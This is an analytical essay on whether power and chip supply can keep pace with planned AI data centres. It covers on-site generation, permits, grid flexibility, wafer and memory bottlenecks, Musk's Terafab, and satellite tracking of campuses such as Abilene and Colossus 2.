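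Gas engines, which work like a lorry's engine but produce 0.5–20 MW each, have become the main alternative to scarce turbines. Utilities seldom want them, so manufacturers can sell most of their output to data centres. In September 2026, 22 manufacturers of on-site equipment had data-centre orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Together they can produce at least 2.1 GW. The IT equipment uses 1.4 GW, but the plant also has to power the cooling and needs spare engines for when others are out of service. Engines also need regular overhauls. Caterpillar's need a partial one after about 20,000 hours, or two and a half years, and a major one after about 80,000 hours, or ten years.

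Small turbines, many of them adapted from jet engines, produce about 30–115 MW each and can reach full power within minutes. A developer who cannot wait until after 2030 can buy another buyer's delivery slot. In one public sale, the buyer paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included. Newkirk and colleagues modelled small turbine plants of 10–20 MW in Colorado and estimated that their electricity would cost 25–30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cost fell by about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour as the modelled plants grew to 320 MW.

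Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they emit far less nitrogen oxide (NOx), the pollutant that causes the most trouble with air permits. One 560 MW fuel-cell project in Texas received its standard air permit in 26 days for a fee of $900. The permit did not show that the project had a customer, a gas supply or any fuel cells. Fuel cells also respond poorly to sudden jumps in demand, so they need large banks of supercapacitors, which store a short burst of power. Oracle's delayed New Mexico site, which switched from turbines to fuel cells, might need about 1,600 MW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW.

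Solar panels with batteries need neither an air permit for combustion nor a pipeline, and Newkirk and colleagues assume they take 24 months to build. However, they need a lot of land. At a good site, panels average about a quarter of their rated output, so a steady 1 GW takes at least 4 GW of panels. Those panels would cover about 68 square kilometres at the 4.17 acres per megawatt in Newkirk's model, not counting spare panels for cloudy weeks.

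The cost of solar power with batteries depends more on the longest run of cloudy days than on the total sunshine in a year. Newkirk and colleagues compared a site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that receives about the same sunlight over a year. Power would cost 21 cents per kilowatt-hour in Colorado and 61 cents in California, because the Californian system has to keep supplying power through a five-day spell with much less sun.

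There is little real-world evidence on running data centres from solar panels and batteries. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, run a site in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. The site was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. A gigawatt campus would need a system about a hundred times as large, or larger still without grid backup.

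### Where on-site plants fail

Gas plants above a certain size face a long air-permit review. In most of the United States, a simple gas plant needs the full federal review if it could emit more than 250 tons of any major pollutant a year. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that generators with good pollution controls, emitting 0.1 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, reach 250 tons at about 259 MW if they run all year. Around Dallas and Houston, where the air already fails the federal ozone standard, the threshold is 25 tons, which about 26 MW of the same generators would reach. Regulators legally have a year to decide on a complete application, but developers also need time to prepare it, and opponents can go to court.

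Developers consider state permitting rules when choosing where to build power plants. xAI put the plant for its Colossus 2 data centre in Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. Mississippi let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without an air permit because they counted as temporary equipment. The state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant in March 2026, while opponents challenged the earlier exemption in federal court.

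Gas supply needs to be checked separately, because a pipeline near the site may have no spare capacity. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 MW of engines. Its permit application covers 5.2 GW, about seven times as much. Until the developer contracts for more gas, a forecast should assume 750 MW.

Gas pipelines can take longer to complete than the generators they supply. A Louisiana pipeline whose main line is only 13 miles long will take 19 months from its federal application to its first gas, even though it needs no compressors. The Information reported that the 303-mile Mountain Valley Pipeline through Appalachia took a decade. Pipelines are quicker to complete in Texas because those that stay within the state mostly need approval from one state agency. Even there, a developer building a private line cannot force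 landowners to sell access, so one refusal can change the route.

SemiAnalysis estimates that data-centre construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Installing engines to generate power requires electricians, who are also needed to wire the data centre. Building large combined-cycle plants requires boilermakers, and the United States has only 10,200 of them. Building sections of a site in a factory cuts licensed electricians' on-site work by about 85%, so the size of the shortage depends partly on how sites are designed.

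An isolated plant also has to match changes in the chips' power use without help from the grid. At xAI's first Colossus site, demand jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the demand. But batteries and fuel cells can't supply the surge of current that trips an ordinary circuit breaker when a cable fails. Engineers can solve this with extra spinning machines or different protection, but few have done so at gigawatt scale.

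Customers have made it easier to supply electricity in time by accepting more interruptions. The American grid is available about 99.93% of the time on average. At many of its own AI data centres, Meta aims for only 99%, which allows 88 hours offline a year, and has no backup generators.

### What a year of delay costs

Newkirk and colleagues compared four ways of powering a site with 100,000 H100 chips: a grid connection, gas turbines, solar with batteries that converts the panels' direct current to alternating current, and solar with batteries that supplies direct current throughout. The researchers designed each system for thousands of locations across the United States and required the on-site systems to meet the full load in 99% of hours. The direct-current solar system was on average 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, cheaper than the alternating-current one.

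On the cost of electricity alone, the grid was usually cheapest. In West Texas, direct-current solar cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while grid power in Houston cost 5.5 cents. The researchers then added the value of the computing lost while each system was under construction:

speed-adjusted cost = (construction + operation + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

The numerator and denominator both cover the project's whole life and discount later years at 7% a year. The researchers valued an hour of one H100 at $2.40, its rental price. Each chip uses about one kilowatt-hour an hour, including cooling, so even expensive electricity costs much less than the computing it supports. Under these assumptions, opening after three years instead of two adds roughly 20 cents to the cost of every kilowatt-hour the site uses over its life. That is about the difference between solar power in West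 Texas and grid power in Houston.

| Time to build a gas plant | Solar with batteries cheapest | Gas cheapest | Grid cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 years | 85% of locations | Almost none | 15% |
| 3 years | 56% | 35% | 9% |

The table gives the speed-adjusted results. The grid was the better option in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and the assumed wait for a connection is three years.

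These results are stronger evidence for the value of speed than for solar being the best choice. Newkirk and colleagues did not model engines or fuel cells, which developers are buying because turbines take so long. They assumed that developers could acquire land without delay, and some of the safety equipment for large direct-current systems is not yet on sale. They also left out the cost of upgrading the grid for a new campus, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

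The estimate of $2.40 for each lost chip-hour may be too high. A developer who opens a year late can also buy the chips a year later, so the loss is closer to the profit on each chip-hour than to its full value. At the median location, the grid becomes the better choice than solar if a chip-hour is worth less than $1.61, so a developer whose profit was below that would do better to wait for the grid in about half of the country.

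### Cutting demand for a few hours

Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most of the time they have capacity to spare. A data centre that promised to use less in those hours could connect without adding to the peak. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* argues that utilities still plan as if every data centre would draw full power during the peak.

The main estimate of how much load this could free comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues. The study added a constant new load to hourly demand in the 22 largest American grid areas. Whenever the total would have passed the old seasonal peak, it cut the new load by enough to stay below that peak. The grid could take 76 GW of new load if these cuts came to 0.25% of the electricity the new users would otherwise consume in a year, 98 GW if they came to 0.5%, and 126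 GW if they came to 1%.

A 0.25% cut in annual use equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, though most cuts would be partial and last longer. If every hour of computing is worth the same to a company, it loses 400 times as much by waiting a year for a connection as by giving up 0.25% of a year's use. The company might lose less than 0.25%, since it could run on batteries or backup generators during the cuts.

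The study does not show that 76 GW could connect immediately. It leaves out limits on local power lines and assumes that the grid can safely meet its previous peak demand. PJM's auctions cast some doubt on that assumption. Flexibility also works less well in a cold spell lasting several days, when batteries run down and backup generators may reach the limits in their air permits.

Still, PJM credits customers with 90% of the demand cuts they promise, close to the rating it gives a nuclear plant. Texas adopted rules in 2026 that let a large user connect at full size if the grid operator can reduce the user's power when lines are overloaded. A user can also bring its own generators and accept a fixed limit on what it takes from the grid, such as 100 MW for a 1 GW site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts, but expect contracts and regulation to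 slow its adoption.

### When money helps

AI companies can pay far more for electricity than most other users. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, with gross margins above 90%. At that rate, a $5 billion power plant would pay for itself in 20 days.

That figure is probably near the top of the range. In June, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt, and companies also use much of their computing for training, which brings in no revenue directly. Rental prices give a more cautious estimate. A 1 GW site can power about 760,000 H100s at 1,310 watts each, and renting them all out at $2.40 an hour each would bring in $16 billion a year. About four months of that revenue would cover the cost of the power plant. If the plant cost twice as much as expected, the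 whole campus would cost only about 10% more.

A rich company can therefore buy a turbine slot, accept inefficient engines, truck in compressed gas until a pipeline opens, or pay for idle spares. Some of these purchases only move the shortage to someone else. If an AI company buys a utility's turbine slot, its campus opens sooner but delays the utility's plant, because the number of turbines stays the same. Engine makers, by contrast, are expanding. INNIO, which supplies the engines at Shackelford County, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030.

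High prices may not bring new plants to the grid quickly either. Crosier and colleagues modelled an investor who owns power plants and can build more. Each new plant lowers the price the investor gets for electricity from all of them, so the investor may stop building while demand is still growing. In a simpler version based on Texas, nobody builds new plants and the wholesale price doubles in ten years, from 3 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. AI companies would hardly notice that increase, and the model assumes that households and ordinary businesses would cut back first.

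Spending more does least to speed up steps that depend on permission or experience. A developer can't pay a regulator to skip the public comment period or a court to rule early, and training a boilermaker takes years. A company that wants 1 GW can avoid some of these problems by choosing another state, but an industry that wants 50 GW in the same two years will run into them nearly everywhere.

### Does power bind?

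Forecasters disagree about how much electricity will limit AI. In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Ten months later, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reported a warning from Goldman Sachs that the grid was becoming AI's biggest constraint. In *AI is going to run out of power* (2026), Horton, a former British energy official, expects AI to outgrow the American grid unless there is much more investment. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, found that 13 of its 23 areas could run short of capacity within ten years. Calvin Butler, who runs the utility company Exelon, warned that rolling blackouts were possible as soon as 2027.

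These views conflict less than they appear to, because most of the warnings are about the grid, and an AI company does not have to wait for it. SemiAnalysis says the grid is running out of spare capacity, but it also counts 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centres, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. If both claims are right, the shortage will make power more expensive and less reliable without stopping the largest companies.

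Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to supply only about 3 GW of IT power by the end of 2026, although 75 GW is on order. Isolated sites need spare generators, so the 75 GW would support less than 75 GW of computers, or about 50 GW at Shackelford County's ratio. If on-site supply doubled every year from 3 GW, it would reach 12 GW at the end of 2028 and 48 GW at the end of 2030. *US Grid Constraints* raises the possibility in its subtitle of more than 40 GW by 2028, which would require supply to grow about 3.7 times a year for two years.

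SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells its data to investors and equipment suppliers and uses both articles to advertise the models behind its figures. Outsiders cannot check its count of orders. In June it expected spare grid capacity to run out in 2027, but by September it had moved that date to 2028. It does, however, report the failed permits, late pipelines and abandoned turbine orders that count against its own forecast. E Source cites a separate tally by Cleanview of 46 data centres, totalling 56 GW, that plan to bypass the grid. The tally supports the view that there is large-scale interest in on-site power, but it covers plans rather than purchases.

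The 3 GW should carry more weight than the 75 GW in a forecast for 2027 or 2028, because a plant that will run by then must already be well advanced in securing equipment, gas and permits. For 2030 the orders matter more, since developers have time to work around a failed permit or a late pipeline. A shortage of grid capacity is a strong reason to doubt a gigawatt campus that has only a place in the grid queue and a promise to open in 2028, but a weak reason to doubt one that has engines on site, a firm gas contract and a permit to run the engines all year.

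## Whether the chips can be made in time

A campus with engines, gas and a permit still needs AI chips, nearly all of which pass through a few companies' factories. A shortage at those factories would limit the whole industry.

### How an AI chip is made

Production starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines for volume production. ASML delivered 48 of them in 2025 and plans to deliver 60 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, according to the former ASML engineer fernandovd in *Terafab*.

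Chip factories, or fabs, use these machines to print circuit patterns on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 mm across. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced wafers, such as the generations called 5 nm and 3 nm. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times before the manufacturer cuts it into dies.

Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) by stacking memory dies. TSMC mounts processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step is known as *advanced packaging*, and TSMC calls its process CoWoS. Server makers then install the finished chips in cabinets, each of which holds 72 in Nvidia's GB200 design.

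A new fab takes much longer to build than a data centre. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said a fab takes two to three years to build, compared with as little as eight months for one of Amazon's data centres. A fab has to replace all its air about every three seconds to keep out dust. Once it is built, the owner has to install specialised machines and learn to make working chips with them.

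Developers can buy gas engines when turbines are scarce, but chipmakers have no such substitute for EUV machines. The machines' mirrors come from the German company Zeiss, which relies on a small group of specialists who train for years. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes and spends months putting it back together. Packaging lines are simpler, and their equipment has lead times of at least seven to nine months, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

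Because of these waits, chipmakers have already made most of the decisions that will determine output in 2027. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, so Dylan Patel expects few new ones to be ready before late 2027 or 2028.

### Converting wafers into gigawatts

The power that a year's chips will need follows from four numbers:

gigawatts per year = wafers per month × 12 × good chips per wafer × facility power per chip

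For Nvidia's B200, fernandovd calculates that 69 of its large dies fit on a wafer. If 70% of them work, the wafer yields 48 good dies, enough for 24 chips at two dies each. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than 98% of chips survive packaging. At about 2,440 watts of facility power per chip, one wafer provides enough chips for 57 kW of data-centre capacity, so 1 GW takes about 17,500 wafers.

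Epoch AI estimates that TSMC and its competitors were making about 1.1 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers a quarter at the end of 2025. If all of those wafers had been made into B200 chips, there would have been enough for about 250 GW of data centres a year. But the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used about a tenth of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. The rest went into phones, PCs and other products.

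Packaging and memory were the tighter limits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and the designers' share of it fell to about 85%. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the next bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects it to remain one through 2027.

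The number of chips that fit on a packaging wafer is uncertain. *Terafab* estimates about ten, while the dimensions of a B200's dies and memory suggest up to 16. The industry's actual output in 2025 gives a better conversion. The world's stock of AI computing tripled that year, so two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year was new. Two-thirds of the 30 GW of chips sold by then is 20 GW, but newer chips need less power for the same computing, so the year's output was probably 15–20 GW.

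During the same year, TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 37,500 wafers a month to 70,000. That is roughly 645,000 wafers over the year, and the four designers used 87% of them. Each gigawatt therefore took 28,000–37,000 packaging wafers, which works out to 11–15 chips per wafer at 2,440 watts per chip.

Estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2026 range from 90,000–110,000 wafers a month, according to Epoch AI, to 130,000, according to a Taiwanese news report cited in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). If AI chips take 85% of that capacity, packaging can support 25–47 GW a year.

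Sales are the best available guide to HBM output. Epoch AI puts them at $35 billion in 2025 and $11.2 billion in the final quarter, 28% above the year's quarterly average. That implies the industry was making enough HBM for 19–26 GW a year by the end of 2025. Samsung aimed to expand its HBM capacity by 47% in 2026. If the other two makers expanded at the same rate, the industry would now be making enough for 28–38 GW a year. Some of the growth in sales may reflect higher prices, in which case the true figure is lower.

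| Input | Annual output | GW a year it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging, end of 2026 | 0.92–1.33 million wafers for AI | 25–47 |
| HBM, end of 2026 | 1.9 times the 2025 total | 28–38 |
| 3 nm wafers, end of 2025, if AI took them all | 1.8 million wafers | 32 |

The last row uses Dylan Patel's estimate that 1 GW of Nvidia's new Rubin systems requires 55,000 wafers of 3 nm silicon. That is about three times the B200 figure, probably because it includes the ordinary processors and network chips that Nvidia is also moving to 3 nm. TSMC has been adding 3 nm capacity quickly, but Google's and Amazon's newest AI chips need it too. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC was still short of 3 nm, 2 nm and packaging capacity in September 2026.

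World chip output at the end of 2026 is therefore about 33 GW a year, with a plausible range of 25–40 GW. The largest uncertainty is the chips' power use. A Rubin chip draws 1,800–2,300 watts, at least 50% more than a B200. If it needs no more packaging or memory, the same factories could supply 50 GW a year or more once Rubin replaces older chips.

Packaging capacity could soon grow faster than the output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because few new memory fabs are due before 2028. Chen reports market talk of at least 200,000 packaging wafers a month in 2027, and AsiaAI.FYI says TSMC plans 260,000 a month by 2028. At the 2025 conversion rate, the first figure would support 55–73 GW a year and the second 72–95 GW.

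By 2030, the supply of EUV machines may limit chip production. Dylan Patel calculates that the wafers for 1 GW of Rubin systems, including 170,000 memory wafers, pass through these machines about 2 million times. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so supplying 1 GW a year takes about 3.5 machines. Patel expects the world to have about 700 machines by the end of the decade, which could supply 200 GW a year if they made only AI chips and the memory for them.

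### A forecast that underestimated chip supply

The same method can test a national forecast. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) compared American forecasts of data-centre demand with the world's chip supply. The study, commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center, warned that other customers could end up paying for power plants that data centres never use.

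The consultancy added up forecasts from grid operators and utilities that cover 77% of American generating capacity, using the low end where a forecaster gave a range. The forecast total grew by 57 GW from 2025 to 2030. The consultancy assumed that each new AI chip would add about 1,500 watts of demand in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030, so the forecast growth would require about 5.8 million chips a year.

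To estimate supply, the study started with the 3.85 million data-centre chips that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It assumed that output would grow at the rate forecast for the wider semiconductor industry, an average of 10.7% a year, and reach 7.9 million chips in 2030. Six years of production would support 63 GW of data centres worldwide. The United States would need 90% of that supply to meet the forecasts of its data-centre demand, although it accounted for slightly less than half of world chip demand. The study concluded that these US forecasts were not credible.

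The study's supply estimate proved far too low. Its assumptions imply 7–8 GW of new chips worldwide in 2025, about half of what the industry made. It assumed that chip output would grow by 32% between 2023 and 2025, but TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. At the present rate, chip production will pass the study's six-year total of 63 GW around the middle of 2027.

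The study's main mistake was to use growth rates for all semiconductors. Production of AI chips can grow much faster than the industry as a whole by taking factory space from other products. The study's starting figure also left out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and Amazon alone had about 1.1 million made in 2025. A Blackwell chip also needs roughly 60% more power than the study assumed, so each chip accounts for more of the forecast demand.

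Newer figures change the result of this comparison. Even if output stopped growing at 33 GW a year, the world would make about 175 GW of chips from 2025 to 2030. The forecast 57 GW would take a third of that. Scaled up to the whole country, the forecast is 74 GW, or 42%, still less than the American share that London Economics International reported. Chip supply therefore gives no reason to reject these forecasts. They could still be too high because developers request power for the same project from several utilities, as the study also found.

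### One buyer's growth and everyone's growth

A company's computing capacity can grow faster than the world's chip supply if the company takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Adding xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta brings the total to roughly 35–45%. Much of the rest probably went to recommendation systems, smaller AI developers and other cloud customers.

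These shares depend on how quickly buyers install their chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Of these, about 16 million were running then if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks.

OpenAI's computing has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the total and both grew fourfold a year while the total kept tripling, their share would rise by a third each year, to 36% after two years and 84% after five. In the sixth year they would need more computing than existed. If all five laboratories grew that fast from a combined 40%, they would need the world's entire supply in a little over three years.

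After that, the laboratories could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would require the industry's spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

Annual targets can conflict in the same way, because there could be enough chips for any one of them but not for all. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week, or 52 GW a year, by about 2030. That is about a quarter of the 200 GW that EUV machines could support, and Dylan Patel calls it reasonable. But Patel thinks Anthropic and Google probably need as much each, and Musk wants 100 GW a year for space. These targets total 256 GW, which would exceed the limit even if the machines made no chips for phones or PCs.

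Money and early orders both help a buyer increase its share. Nvidia placed large, non-cancellable orders before its rivals, and in 2025 it used 58.5% of TSMC's packaging capacity and 69% of the world's HBM. According to Dylan Patel, Google realised late in 2025 that it needed more chips, but TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026. Allocations do change, though, and Chen reports that Amazon recently obtained more 3 nm capacity. Knowing what a company's chip suppliers have already reserved therefore helps to test its plan.

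### Terafab

On 21 March 2026 Musk announced Terafab, a project to make processors, memory and packaging for one terawatt (1,000 GW) of computing a year. About 80% of that computing would go into orbit. Musk said the world's chip industry was making about 2% of what his companies would need. Two per cent of a terawatt is 20 GW, close to the estimate of 15–20 GW for 2025. At the end of 2026, a terawatt a year is still about 30 times world output.

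The *Terafab* essay uses Nvidia's Blackwell systems as a model to test the target against each main input. A terawatt would take about 600 million chips a year.

| Input | Needed for 1 TW a year | Compared with the present |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 25–30 million a year | 6–8 times TSMC's output |
| Packaging wafers | 60 million a year | About 40 times TSMC's capacity |
| HBM stacks | 4.8 billion a year | 12–15 times world output |
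| EUV machines | About 430 | 1.3 times all those in use |

The HBM multiple is probably too low, because it is based on an assumed world output of 300–400 million stacks a year. That would be enough for about 40 million chips with eight stacks each. TSMC can package perhaps a third as many chips, so HBM would be plentiful if that output figure were right.

The EUV figure also looks too low. At Dylan Patel's rate of 3.5 machines per gigawatt, a terawatt a year needs 3,500 machines, eight times the essay's figure. He counts nearly three times as many passes per gigawatt and assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour, while the essay uses ASML's published speed of 220. At the published speed, the 330 machines in use at the end of 2025 could have made about 540 million passes a year. The world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers needed only about 65 million. Memory and other chips used some of the rest,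 but Patel's slower speed is more plausible because so much spare capacity would be hard to reconcile with chipmakers' demand for more machines.

Even the fab that Musk has described would fall short. Dylan Patel says Musk wants it to process a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. If all 12 million wafers a year were used for processors and network chips, they would be enough for about 200 GW of systems a year, based on Patel's figure for wafers per gigawatt of Rubin systems. If the fab also had to make the memory, its output would be enough for only about 50 GW a year.

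Musk's Terafab will use Intel's 14A manufacturing process. This saves it from having to develop its own, which is one of the hardest parts of the project. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanrooms in a year or two, but doubts that he could quickly develop a process for making advanced chips.

No law of physics rules out a terawatt a year, and Musk gave no deadline. The target could not be met by 2030, because it would take 3,500 EUV machines and the world would have about 700. If world output doubled every two years from 33 GW, it would reach a terawatt in about 2036, and Terafab would have to make all of it to meet its target. The most ambitious plan that fernandovd considers realistic is 50–100 GW a year, built up over a decade. At Patel's rate, that would take 175–350 EUV machines, or two to four years of ASML's entire planned output.

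### Chips or power

Dylan Patel expects chips to replace power as the main limit on AI over the next few years, because fabs and their machines take longer to build than power plants and data centres. He expects ASML's output to be the limit by 2028 or 2029. There are already signs of a shortage. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Google has also had to install Nvidia chips in its data centres because it cannot get enough of its own made.

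Patel also argues that AI can no longer expand by taking capacity from phones and PCs. This is doubtful for processors, because phones, PCs and other non-AI products still used about nine-tenths of advanced wafers in 2025, so AI companies could gain plenty of capacity by outbidding other buyers. The argument is stronger for HBM, since the four designers already used about 90% of it. Memory makers can switch production from ordinary memory to HBM, but a wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits.

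In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that chip supply can expand. Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could pay for TSMC's previous three years of investment. The EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data centres costs about $50 billion. Buyers could therefore pay for new fabs with a small part of their budgets. Some have reportedly offered to fund SK Hynix's production lines and EUV machines.

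The argument that chip supply can grow to meet demand is much stronger for 2030 than for 2027. Packaging can expand quickly because its equipment takes only months to arrive, and TSMC almost doubled its packaging capacity in 2025. But a memory fab ordered today will not produce chips until about 2029. Even with more money, ASML would have to wait for its suppliers to train specialists.

Developers could also use older fabs, which make 7 nm chips without EUV machines. Dylan Patel thinks this is possible if demand becomes extreme, but unlikely because the chips would be much slower and use more power for the same work. A company could meet a target in gigawatts this way and still have far less computing power than newer chips would provide with the same electricity.

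For 2027, chip supply and American power supply are too close to say with confidence which will be the tighter limit. If the world makes 33–45 GW of AI chips that year and the United States takes half, the country will need about 16–22 GW of power for them. SemiAnalysis expects all new American power sources to add about 15 GW of accredited capacity to the grid that year, and other users will need some of it. On-site plants might add another 3 GW if their output doubles. American developers could therefore lack power for some of their chips, while a company with spare power, in the United States or elsewhere, is short of chips.

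## Checking construction progress and the record of earlier promises

A data centre that will open within a year is usually already visible from above. National limits on power and chips apply to the industry as a whole, but an analyst can check a single campus's schedule by looking at what the developer has built so far and how long similar buildings took.

### What outsiders can see

Analysts usually learn of a site from an announcement, a news report or a permit, then follow it in satellite images. Free images arrive roughly every three days and are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, an analyst has to buy images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less. Epoch AI looks for three features that warehouses and factories seldom have together: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

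Public documents show some of what images can't. Air-quality permits list a site's generators and their sizes, building permits give planned completion dates, and grid operators publish the new loads they are preparing for. Equipment orders show that a developer has committed money. Crusoe, which built the Stargate campus in Abilene, ordered ten gas turbines in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

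All of this evidence can mislead. Backup generators often match a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly have fewer, so counting generators can understate their power. Grid filings can include load that hasn't been built yet. The grid operator MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the campus at 369 MW of IT power, or about 440–520 MW for the whole site.

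### From fans to megawatts

Where the cooling equipment is visible, Epoch AI uses it to estimate a site's IT power, which it then multiplies by the peak PUE to get facility power:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the equipment also removes from power supplies and lights. Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

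One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's rule of thumb is that every 3 gallons a minute carry away about 4.4 kW, so the flow in the permit corresponds to 212 MW.

The model's estimates were about that close in both cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity. In others, where it had only a reference figure such as the number of chips, the estimates were 77–118% of that figure. Errors can be larger because the same cooling unit can remove up to twice as much heat, or half as much, depending on how the operator runs it. Misidentifying the equipment can cause even larger errors. Epoch AI at first took the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW,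 about four times its present estimate for the site's only working building.

The method doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead relies on permits, chip efficiency and outside reporting for the campus in Indiana.

Colossus 2 is easier to check because there are several kinds of evidence. SpaceX's listing documents describe two groups of chips there, whose servers draw about 210 and 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 400 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* adds its usual 14% for shared equipment to the 830 MW total, giving 946 MW of IT power. The cooling equipment in place by June could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW, so the three estimates agree to within about 10%. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* separately counts 1.3 GW of generating capacity for the site, enough for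 946 MW of computers at any PUE up to 1.37.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that its database covered 86 sites and about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. By early December, the database covered 99 sites and an estimated 46%, with a 90% range of 30–79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, and the database leaves out planned sites where construction hasn't started. It is therefore a good source on a named campus, but chip sales are a better guide to the world's total capacity.

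### Finished buildings and working ones

A data centre can look complete from above months before its computers run. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and it assumes a longer delay if it can't see cooling or power equipment. It also looks for smaller clues, such as whether construction vehicles have left and cars fill the car park.

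Those clues misled Epoch AI at Abilene. On 17 April 2026, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four working buildings, two of which had looked finished in an image from late March. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that it then moved its dates for the third and fourth buildings to late May and for the last two from July to November. Even late May may have been too early, since Cleanview cited a Crusoe press release in June as evidence that the third and fourth buildings were still not online.

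Satellite images are therefore better at ruling out an opening than at confirming one. A building without chillers isn't running a gigawatt of AI chips, but chillers may be in place while the site still needs racks, cables or tests. Confusingly, companies call a site "operational" both when it has started to draw power and when its computers are working.

### How long a gigawatt takes

In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025), Epoch AI projected that sites would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. None of the sites had reached 1 GW at the time. Three have since done so, according to Epoch AI's later estimates.

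| Site | Construction began | Reached 1 GW of facility power | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | June 2026 | 1.3 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | March 2026 | 2.1 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | November 2026 (estimate) | 2.4 |

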